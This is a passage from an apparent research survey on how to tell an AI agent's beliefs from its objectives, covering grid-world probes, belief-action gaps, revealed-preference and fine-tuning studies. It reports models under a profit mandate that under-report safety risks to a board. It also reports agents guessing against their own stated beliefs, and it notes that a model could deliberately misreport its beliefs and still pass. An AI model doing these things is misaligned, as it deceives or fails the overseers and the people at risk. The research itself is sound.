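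A more precise edit set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the maze. The agent then always went to the remaining arm. When the author shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. So the edit controlled which places the agent treated as worth visiting, not which objects it wanted.

The proposal applies only to networks that contain a general search process, and nobody has shown that either of these small networks does, so these results don't refute it. The networks may instead have learned direct responses to what is on the screen, in which case there was no search to retarget. But the results count against assuming that a network has one replaceable goal just because it behaves as if it is pursuing a goal.

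### Three causes of a wrong choice

Readouts of beliefs and goals are also useful for explaining mistakes. Suppose a missed fault costs 20 and the inspector wrongly keeps a silent part. The posterior should be about 0.06, which is above the discard threshold of 1/21, or about 0.048. The inspector could have gone wrong in three ways:

| Cause | Belief that the part is faulty | Cost it uses | Does keeping the part fit both? |
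|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.02 | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong objective | 0.06 | 3 | Yes |
| Failure to act on what it has | 0.06 | 20 | No |

Two studies in 2026 tried to separate such causes in a language model. Both used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In both, the prompt showed a grid of walls and open cells as text, and the model chose one move at a time towards a goal cell.

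### A language model's map of a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model agent on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from fully open to maze-like. The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

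Some of the model's mistakes might come from a distorted objective. When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it was trained on text about games. It might then value keys for themselves, or it might wrongly believe that it needs one. A tester could ask the model, before each move towards the key, whether the key will help it reach the goal.

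The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason. Given the coordinates of a cell, the probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A probe with one hidden layer did best on 11 × 11 grids, where it classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The reconstructed map was imprecise, but on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions. The prompt already states what every cell contains, so the map would probably not count as learned under Li and colleagues' criteria. It does show that the model's activations still held some of this information just before it began to reason.

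The researchers used the decoded map to check whether the model's bad moves made sense given what it seemed to believe. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures comes from inaccurate representations, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion needs a comparison in the other direction, because a faulty probe can also make a bad move look sensible by chance. The reported rates allow a rough calculation of how often a move was optimal on only one of the two grids:

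| Grid size | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only on the true grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | about 1% of moves | about 9% of moves |
| 15 × 15 | about 13% of moves | about 13% of moves |

If the decoded map exactly matched the model's beliefs, and the model acted on them, the first column should be much larger than the second. On small grids the reverse is true, so the model must have had better information than the probe recovered. On large grids the two are equal, so some of the model's beliefs may be false, but the result doesn't show how many. Arghal and colleagues found a better fit when they counted up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to fit one of them.

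They also tried editing the map. They took pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and the best moves differed, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers did change it, whether they did so at the part of the prompt containing the grid or just before the answer. But the model gets information about the grid only through the activations at the grid's part of the prompt, so replacing all of those is nearly the same as giving it a different grid and doesn't isolate a belief.

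Li and colleagues anticipate this difficulty. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every layer reads from and writes to a shared stream of activations. Even if a probe can read a world model at one layer, an effective edit may have to change several layers.

### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, measured beliefs and inferred values together. It used a single 9 × 9 grid in which the model had to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. The data covered 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. Probes read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and together these gave a probability $q(s)$ for each state $s$.

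To infer what the model wanted, they assigned a value $g(s)$ to each state, calculated as a linear function of the model's activations in that state. They chose the function that best predicted the model's moves, on the assumption that it prefers moves to more valuable states. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the *belief-action gap* is the value lost by not choosing the best action for the decoded belief:

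$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a'))]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a))]$$

A second quantity, $I$, is how much more the agent could gain if it knew the state before choosing:

$$I=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\Big[\max_{a'}g(T(s,a'))\Big]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}[g(T(s,a'))]$$

Suppose the parts inspector, under its original costs, keeps a part after an alarm. The expected cost is 1.50. Discarding the part would have an expected cost of 0.50, and an inspector that knew the truth would incur no cost. The gap $R$, which comes from failing to act on its beliefs, is therefore 1.00, and $I$, which comes from not knowing the truth, is 0.50.

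The researchers compared decisions that the model made without reasoning with those it made after reasoning:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total, $R+I$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |

For states outside the probes' training data, the probes' accuracy on the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it. The model's moves became more consistent with its decoded beliefs even though those beliefs became less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning doesn't improve decisions simply by giving the model a more precise representation of the grid.

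The size of the gap is hard to interpret, however. On new states, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If the values don't describe the model's goal, its moves will seem inconsistent with them even when it acts perfectly on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the values fit better after reasoning. And since they computed the values from activations that also encode beliefs, the measurements of values and beliefs aren't independent.

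### Correct reports and wrong moves

Direct questions give simpler evidence that the model can fail to act on a correct belief. In three cases where it tried to walk into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Walking into a wall wastes a move under almost any objective, so a strange goal is an unlikely explanation. But three cases are only an illustration, and the model answered in a separate run, where it may have worked out something it had not used when choosing its move.

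In a larger analysis, the researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers also asked it six questions about the current state, such as whether the cell to the left was a wall. In the decisions they examined this way, the preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of these cases did any of the six answers change from right to wrong or wrong to right. In 161 cases the model switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six answers were correct.

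So most changes of mind did not come from correcting or losing one of these six facts, but they could still have come from other beliefs. The questions covered the neighbouring walls, the key and the door, but not the length of each route. Someone who knows all the nearby walls can still misjudge which route is shorter.

### Changing the text or the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move that went with the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that went with the prompt 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that named the model's second choice as the correct move always made it switch if it had given the move it was going to make a probability below 0.7. When that probability was above 0.95, the model switched 62.5% of the time.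 A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations near the end of the reasoning had much less effect. The researchers chose this location because a probe there could detect how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the activations of the last twelve words or word fragments with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. These results apply only to the layers and edits the researchers tried. The model may also store its preferred move somewhere other than where the probe detects how decided it is.

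The text edits gave the model a conclusion, so they bypassed both its beliefs and its objective. The same method could test each separately. One inserted sentence could say that the cell to the left is a wall, and another could say that the goal is now to reach the key. If the objective is separate from the beliefs, the model should avoid moving left after the first edit but still report its original goal when asked. After the second, it should head for the key and still describe the walls correctly.

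## Measuring beliefs and payoffs in language models

A tester can ask a language model what it believes, which is impossible with an Atari agent or a mouse in a maze. But the answer is only one more output, and the model may not rely on the probability it reports when it makes a choice. The tester therefore has to collect reports and choices separately and check whether they fit together:

1. Choose cases with a yes-or-no state that the tester knows and the model doesn't, such as whether a patient has diabetes.
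2. Show the model the evidence and ask for a probability. Repeat this to measure how much its answers vary.
3. In a fresh conversation, show it the same evidence and ask for a choice.
4. Change the stated payoffs and ask for the choice again.
5. Check whether one probability per case explains the choices under all the payoffs.
6. Ask for the probability once more, next to the choice, to see whether the payoffs have moved it.

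Suppose the parts inspector is a language model and, after an alarm, reports a probability of 0.5 that the part is faulty. It discards the part when a missed fault costs twice as much as a wasted part, and keeps it when the costs are reversed. The thresholds for discarding are 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, so any probability between them, including the reported 0.5, is consistent with both choices. If the inspector had reported 0.9, it should have discarded the part both times. If it had kept the part at the lower threshold and discarded it at the higher one, no single probability could explain its choices.

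The conversations have to be separate because experiments with people have found that stating a belief can change the choice that follows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the fact that a language model retains nothing between conversations.

### Two conditions on a reported belief

Yamin and colleagues ask whether a model's choices could come from a roughly rational agent that really holds the belief the model reports. Such an agent need not always take the best action. It takes each action $a$ with some probability $q_a$, and it sets these probabilities to maximise

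$$\sum_a q_a\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,u(a,s)-\Omega(q)$$

Here $P(s\mid o)$ is the posterior, $u(a,s)$ is the utility of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that can stop the agent from always taking the best action. Depending on its form, $\Omega$ can make the agent err more often when its options are close in value, or make it less likely to depart from a default policy.

The evidence enters this formula only through the belief. Two conditions follow, and because they hold for any such utility and penalty, the tester doesn't need to know either:

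- *Sufficiency*: once the tester knows the reported belief, the choice carries no further information about the true state.
- *Monotonicity*: as the reported probability of a state rises, choices shift towards actions that are relatively better in that state.

Suppose the inspector reports a 0.5 probability of a fault for each of 100 parts and discards half of them. If 35 of the discarded parts are faulty but only 15 of the kept ones are, the inspector's choices used information that its reports left out, and the sufficiency condition fails. The monotonicity condition fails if the inspector discards fewer parts as its reported probability of a fault rises. If it can also send parts for manual inspection, the tester may not know where that action ranks. The method searches for any ranking of the three actions under which the inspector's choices shift consistently in one direction as the reported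 probability rises.

The utility may depend on the action and the state, but not on the evidence. Otherwise a tester could explain any behaviour by preferences alone, for example by supposing that the inspector likes discarding parts when an alarm sounds and has no belief about faults.

An agent that reports random numbers and acts at random satisfies the sufficiency condition, so the tester needs both conditions. If both hold, some agent of roughly this kind with the reported beliefs would produce the same data, but this doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs. An inspector that always acts on three times the odds it reports would pass, because its reports contain all the information it uses and rank the parts correctly. A model that is sophisticated enough could also pass while deliberately misreporting.

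The experiment tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, which covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases. For each case, the model reported the probability of the condition and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The tasks stated no payoffs, so the models had to supply their own.

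All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To measure the size of the discrepancies, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the model's reported probability, first alone and then together with the model's choice. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, but the discrepancies varied by task. For DeepSeek-R1, the reduction was 22.4% on heart disease and close to zero on diabetes.

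The results were better for the monotonicity condition. Nine of the 16 pairs clearly satisfied it, six were consistent with a weak form that allows choices to stay the same, and one, Llama on the fever task, violated it. A weak result can mean only that a model made nearly the same choice every time, which gives the tester little to examine.

The researchers also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the probability that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of another fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually broke this rule by more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the choice tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A reported belief can therefore guide choices without being part of a coherent set of probabilities.

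### One belief under many payoffs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, varied the payoffs. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, each of nine models answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, one asked for a decision without payoffs, and twelve asked for a decision under stated terms. The same terms appeared in three forms:

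| Instructed threshold | Cost of missing the event, relative to a false alarm | Equivalent bet |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2 points or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4 points or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | Win 9 points or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19 points or lose 1 |

An agent that only cares about expected points should make the same choice across each row. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number $z$ for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all 16 answers. To predict decisions under a form that the fit had not included, they used

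$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{\Pr(\text{don't act})}=\alpha+\beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z}-\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. If missing the event costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, $\tau$ is $1/(r+1)$ and the bracket equals the log posterior odds plus $\ln r$. This is the sum from the inspection rule, in which the evidence and the costs contribute separate terms. An ideal inspector would have $\alpha=0$ and a very large $\beta$.

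For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the three likelihood questions predicted the decisions well, and beliefs inferred from the decisions predicted the likelihood answers. Given two cases with different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for a form of payoff or a subject area left out of the fit. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the reported probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models did much worse on all these measures.

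A model can rank cases correctly and still misapply the payoffs, so Smolin and Wilder also estimated the value of $z$ at which each model became equally likely to act or not. Of the three models whose thresholds they show, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed values. The thresholds for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further from those values and depended on the form of the prompt. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. This could be risk aversion, which would be part of the objective and not an error.

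Leakage, where the payoffs affect the agent's belief, could also put the threshold in the wrong place. The fit assumes that the belief in each case stays the same when the payoffs change. If a change in payoffs raised the belief, the fit would record a lower threshold instead. The tester can detect this only by asking for the probability again alongside the choice.

The belief may also change as the model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then collected five probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability from one conversation is therefore a noisy measure of the belief behind a choice in another. This noise makes even an honest report fail the sufficiency condition, because the choice carries information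 about the belief that the report missed. This may explain some of the failures in the diagnostic tasks.

### Costs inferred from choices

If a model's reported probabilities are good enough, a tester can use them to work out what the model's choices treat as costly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same four models and diagnostic tasks. They gave each model three unknown costs, for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. From these and the reported probability they calculated the expected loss $L(a)$ of each action, and they chose the costs that best fitted

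$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{-\alpha L(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\alpha L(a')}}$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably the model picks the action with the lowest expected loss. After an alarm, the expected loss is 1.5 for keeping the part and 0.5 for discarding it, so the inspector discards the part 73% of the time if $\alpha$ is 1 and 95% if $\alpha$ is 3. Doubling every loss and halving $\alpha$ leaves these percentages unchanged. The researchers therefore set $\alpha$ to 1 and interpreted only the ratios between losses.

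They also asked the models to report their own costs. The table gives the share of choices that each set of costs predicts correctly.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs when the prompt included the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
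| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the choices they predict. In some tasks a model also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. But the reported costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer of its choices than picking at random among the three actions, which would match 33%.

The inferred payoffs can also be wrong if the model acts on different beliefs from those it reports. A model that acts on higher odds of a disease than it reports will seem to give missed cases more weight than it does, like the earlier inspector that tripled the odds it was told. Adding random noise to the reports barely changed the estimated ratios, but that check can't detect a consistent distortion like this one.

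Yamin and colleagues then tried to change one component at a time. When the prompt stated a cost function, the inferred costs usually moved towards it, though some overshot and a minority moved away from it. They predicted how much the losses would fall if each model adopted the stated costs and kept its beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs inferred after the prompt, although they had inferred those costs from the same choices whose results they were predicting.

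Changing the beliefs had a less predictable effect. When the prompt supplied the true probability, the prediction that assumed unchanged costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. After receiving a probability, the models acted as if the cost of deferring had risen, which in behavioural terms is leakage from the beliefs to the objective.

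However, the models' goals may not have changed. A model might defer because it treats its own estimate as unreliable, and the three-cost formula has no term for that. Giving the model its own earlier estimate also made it more decisive, even though this added no information about the patient. A tester could check this explanation by giving the model the same probability with different descriptions of the probability's reliability.

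### Careless choices and short horizons

An agent may choose badly because it is inconsistent or doesn't look far ahead, and a method that ignores this will infer the wrong preferences. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimates $\alpha$, the agent's sensitivity to expected utility, instead of setting it to 1. This requires a fixed utility scale, so the paper assigns set values to the worst and best outcomes. In simulations the method recovered $\alpha$ precisely, but the beliefs and utilities remained poorly determined because a change in one could offset a change in the other. The method can therefore measure how consistently an agent pursues its objective, but it can't establish what the objective is.

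A standard remedy is to add choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, because the agent's own beliefs about the state don't affect those choices. Helzner shows that this identifies the utilities in principle, but with a realistic number of choices it narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. He also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and bets on urns, while varying how randomly the models generated text. He detected a structured effect of this randomness on $\alpha$ in two of the four combinations of model and task.

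Decisions with later consequences bring in more explanations. In a common-pool game, players take from a shared stock that can run out. A player who takes too much may care little about the others, but may also look only one round ahead. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate these possibilities together. Their model has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also has parameters for how an imperfect player chooses:

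- how much less later consequences count
- how often the player plans only one step ahead
- how reliably it picks the action it values most
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it lapses and chooses without regard to value

Without the last parameter, an estimator has to attribute every slip to preferences or general unreliability. For instance, if the inspector accidentally keeps one in twenty of the parts that are certainly faulty, it would seem to give missed faults less weight than it does.

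Abels and his co-authors assigned language models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three social dilemmas. Estimating the models' preferences and imperfections together predicted unseen choices better than assuming optimal planning. The researchers also measured the same preferences with 15 standard instruments from behavioural economics. Those measurements did not consistently predict play, but estimates fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

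The method cannot separate a player who gives later rounds no weight from one who plans only one step ahead, because the two behave identically. More importantly, it relies on an assumption about how the player expects its partner to behave. If a player takes too much because it expects its partner to empty the stock, the method may record that belief as selfishness. Abels and his co-authors can therefore distinguish preferences from several kinds of poor choice, but not from a false belief about the partner.

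### Preferred outcomes and the quality of work

The preferences a model shows in one kind of choice may not influence its behavior elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. A single ranking, fitted for each model and type of outcome, predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

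Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs of entries, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the prompts had offered. Other comparisons used the same tasks and judges:

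| What the prompts compared | Win rate of the first | Combinations of model and task with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | not applicable |

The appeals for effort show that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. The harmful outcomes show that a stated consequence can affect the work, although refusals learned in training may explain that effect better than a general ranking of outcomes does. The 95% confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which allows for a very small effect, but not one close to the effect of asking for effort.

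The models' beliefs could still explain the result, because a model that strongly prefers an outcome has no reason to work harder if it doubts that the sponsor exists or that a better essay would win. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure those beliefs. A tester could ask each model how likely it thinks the sponsor is to pay, and compare the models that find the promise credible with those that don't.

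A ranking of outcomes is not enough to identify the objective behind a model's other behaviour, because it describes only what the model chooses when asked to compare two outcomes. If an engineer changed the ranking, those choices might change while the model's essays, or its actions as an agent, stayed the same. The tester therefore has to measure the effect of the change in the task that matters. Preferences may carry over to some tasks and not others. Slama and colleagues, whose study Zhou and Ackerman review, found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

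### Fine-tuning a model to apply stated payoffs

Developers may be able to train the link between belief and choice directly. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) used six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with cases drawn from 20 public datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, a model estimates the probability that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who would drop out, the model should offer support whenever the probability is at least 0.091.

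The researchers first measured each model's belief by averaging five reports it gave from the evidence alone. They then added payoffs and asked for a probability and a choice together. Asking for both let them distinguish two errors that they could not tell apart from a wrong choice alone. The model's belief might change when only the payoffs had changed, or its choice might contradict the probability it gave in the same answer.

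Reports vary from one attempt to the next, so even a stable belief will seem to move a little. If a report made with the payoffs has standard deviation $\sigma_C$ and one made without them has $\sigma_A$, chance alone produces an average difference of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{5}}$$

For example, this amount is 0.087 when both standard deviations are 0.1. The researchers subtracted its square from the squared change in beliefs before reporting how far beliefs had moved.

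When the untrained models answered without writing out their reasoning, a quarter to half of their choices contradicted their own stated probabilities. Adding payoffs also moved their beliefs by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond chance. The objective therefore leaked into these models' beliefs, and the models also failed to combine the two correctly.

The researchers trained each model on its own original beliefs, each paired with the choice that minimised expected loss under that belief. They never used the true outcome as a target, so a model could not improve by learning more about students or patients. They trained one version to give only the probability and the choice, and another to write out the calculation first.

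| Tested on | Choices that contradict the stated belief | Movement of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| New subject areas | Short answers did about as well as in familiar areas | Two to three times as much as in familiar areas |
| New ways of presenting payoffs | More errors, especially when training included nothing similar | At most 0.02 more than with familiar presentations |

Training models to give short answers made those answers more coherent in every setting. When training had left out a whole class of presentations, such as bets and trades, the answers still contradicted each other in 16% to 43% of cases. Training models to write out the calculation produced the most coherent answers, with errors below 2% on familiar presentations for three of the larger models. But on unfamiliar classes, three models trained this way did worse than they had with step-by-step reasoning before training. They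 had apparently learned to calculate with payoffs presented in familiar ways, but could not always extract the costs from a new description.

The researchers used the same five pairs of costs in training and testing, so the results don't show transfer to a new cost ratio. A stricter test would leave a ratio such as 3 to 1 out of training and use it in testing. The payoffs also came from the prompt in every case. As with any change announced by instruction, success doesn't show that an objective the model learned in training is separate from its beliefs.

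Yamin and colleagues also tested what happens when a necessary cost is missing. They replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. The model should then report its belief, identify what is missing and decline to choose. Untrained models giving short answers recognised the situation correctly in 11% to 43% of all items, including those with both costs present. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. A single model trained both to check for missing costs and to choose made worse choices than a model trained only to choose, so the researchers used one model to check and passed the complete cases to another. This combination gave fully correct answers in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six base models.

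### Rewarding action on verified beliefs

An agent that gathers its own evidence also has to decide when it has enough. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object hidden under one of four cups. An agent that has lifted two cups without finding the object should lift another, but untrained agents often wrote that two cups remained possible and then guessed. Rewarding only correct final answers doesn't fix this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search.

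The researchers' method uses the fact that a training simulator knows how the evidence relates to the hidden answer. At every step, the simulator calculates the exact posterior $b$. A reference policy $\pi^*$, which looks ahead from that posterior, then scores the agent's action $u$:

$$R=\log\pi^*(u\mid b)$$

With two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0 and guessing scores −7.42, even if the guess is right. Before each action, the agent writes down which answers it considers possible. The reward doesn't depend on this line, but training reinforces the whole turn, so it changes the line as well as the action.

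Sin and colleagues trained three image-input models on seven kinds of game. They tested the models on new games of the same kinds (HiddenGames) and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent solves puzzles that it sees through a small moving window, and in RoboQuest it does tasks in simulated kitchens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The agent wrote a belief line both times.

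| Model | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.9 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 29.9 | 39.8 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.5 → 36.2 | 18.2 → 28.7 | 34.0 → 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.1 → 48.5 | 23.9 → 32.1 | 41.3 → 54.0 |

When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line listed several possible answers, untrained agents answered on 3% to 68% of turns and trained agents on 0.1% to 2.2%. Training did not make the lines consistently more accurate. The gain came from gathering more evidence before answering, since trained agents were right no more often than untrained ones with the same amount of evidence.

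Acting on a belief doesn't help much when the belief is wrong. On Pro-Worlds, 84% to 90% of the trained agents' answers still came before the evidence was sufficient. Since the agents rarely answered while their line listed several possibilities, most of these mistakes must have come from ruling out answers too soon. But training a model to state accurate beliefs is evidently a different task from training it to act on them. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-VL-4B only for the accuracy of the line, its score on HiddenGames was 24.6%, almost the same as before training, and its score on RoboQuest fell to 19.7%.

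The agents transferred what they had learned to new environments, but the objective was always to find the right answer without taking too long. A simple rule would meet that objective: keep looking while the line lists several answers, and answer when it lists one. Like the inspector's two-row table, this rule works only while the payoffs stay roughly the same. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and two cups remain. Guessing earns 0.5 points on average, while lifting another cup guarantees a correct answer but carries a penalty. If the penalty is more than 0.5 points, the agent should guess, but an agent that has learned only the rule would lift the cup anyway.

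## Whether a new objective alters a language model's beliefs

A developer can give a language model a new objective by prompting or retraining it. Either method may also change the model's beliefs, which is the leakage defined earlier. Explicit payoffs can cause this leakage, as they did in the small models that Yamin and colleagues later fine-tuned. Companies usually state their objectives less precisely, with phrases such as "maximize profitability".

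### A profit mandate and three safety documents

Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested whether such a phrase changes how models judge safety risks. Eight reasoning models of the 2025 generation played an assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each of 3,600 trials, the model read one document, rated the severity of what it found and recommended whether to tell the board. Every document paired a warning sign with an employee's reassuring explanation:

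- Workplace incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator notes that this is still below a reporting threshold.
- One shift worked 20% of the hours and had 7 of the 12 near misses, which the plant's safety manager puts down to better reporting.
- A product's eye-irritation score falls on the boundary between two hazard classes, and the regulatory manager argues for the less strict one.

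The prompts differed in only one paragraph, which the control left out. The abstract mandate made profitability the primary objective and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing material risks. The balanced mandate also listed the costs of each mistake.

| | No mandate | Abstract mandate | Balanced mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% | 66.0% |
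| Accepted the reassurance, compared with no mandate | | +6.8 points | +5.4 points |
| Severity ratings | "low" in 0.3% | lower overall | lower overall |

The models differed widely. Under the abstract mandate, o4-mini accepted the reassurance 20.7 points more often, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model barely changed. In a follow-up on four models, a bare profit objective raised acceptance by 8.3 points and a safety objective changed it by only 0.6. From this, So argues that the models weren't merely following instructions, since a safety instruction should then have made them more cautious. But the company policies in every prompt already required them to report worrying safety trends to the board, so a safety objective may have added little.

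### Beliefs, thresholds and reports

If the mandate had only raised the threshold for telling the board, the severity ratings should have stayed the same. For instance, when a higher cost of waste makes the parts inspector start keeping parts after an alarm, it should still put their chance of being faulty at 0.5. An answer of 0.3 would mean that something besides the threshold had changed. Because the severity ratings did change, So concludes that the mandate affects what the models perceive as well as what they recommend.

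However, a severity rating, unlike a probability, can combine how likely harm is with how much it matters, and the latter is part of the objective. The study also acknowledges that the form didn't specify whether "severity" meant harm to people or damage to the business. A model told to maximise profit could rate the same four incidents as less severe for the business without changing any belief about them.

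The models may also have reported a different rating without changing their belief. Each model reasoned first and then gave its rating and its recommendation in one answer, so a model that had decided not to bother the board could have picked a rating to match. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their reasoning traces, with or without a mandate, but this doesn't show how likely they thought an accident was. Because the ratings are ambiguous, So treats the recommendation to the board as the main result, but either a new threshold or a new belief could change that recommendation.

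A tester could keep the mandate in the prompt, remove the decision, and ask for the probability of a lost-time injury in the next quarter. If that probability changed with the mandate, it would be much better evidence of leakage, especially if the model also accepted different odds on a bet about the injury. Varying how long the model reasons would also help. In a small preliminary test, the mandate's effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 at high reasoning effort.

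### Rewarding only part of a belief

With retraining, a tester can avoid relying on reports by building a world in which the correct belief is known. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, asked what happens to a belief when a new reward depends on only part of it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Create a hidden state with two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. Both change at random over time and together produce a stream of symbols.
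2. Train a small network to predict the next symbol. The networks came very close to the best possible predictions, and a linear probe could read the Bayesian posterior over both variables from their activations.
3. Retrain the network to choose a symbol at certain points, with a reward of 1 if the symbol belongs to the current value of the task variable. In the main design several symbols belong to each value and earn the same reward.
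4. Calculate which differences between beliefs the reward ignores.
5. Measure what has happened to those differences inside the network.

The fourth step needs only the definition of the world. If $b$ is the vector of probabilities for the hidden states, the expected rewards of the actions are $Mb$ for some fixed matrix $M$. A change $d$ in the belief makes no difference to the rewards if

$$Md=0\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i d_i=0$$

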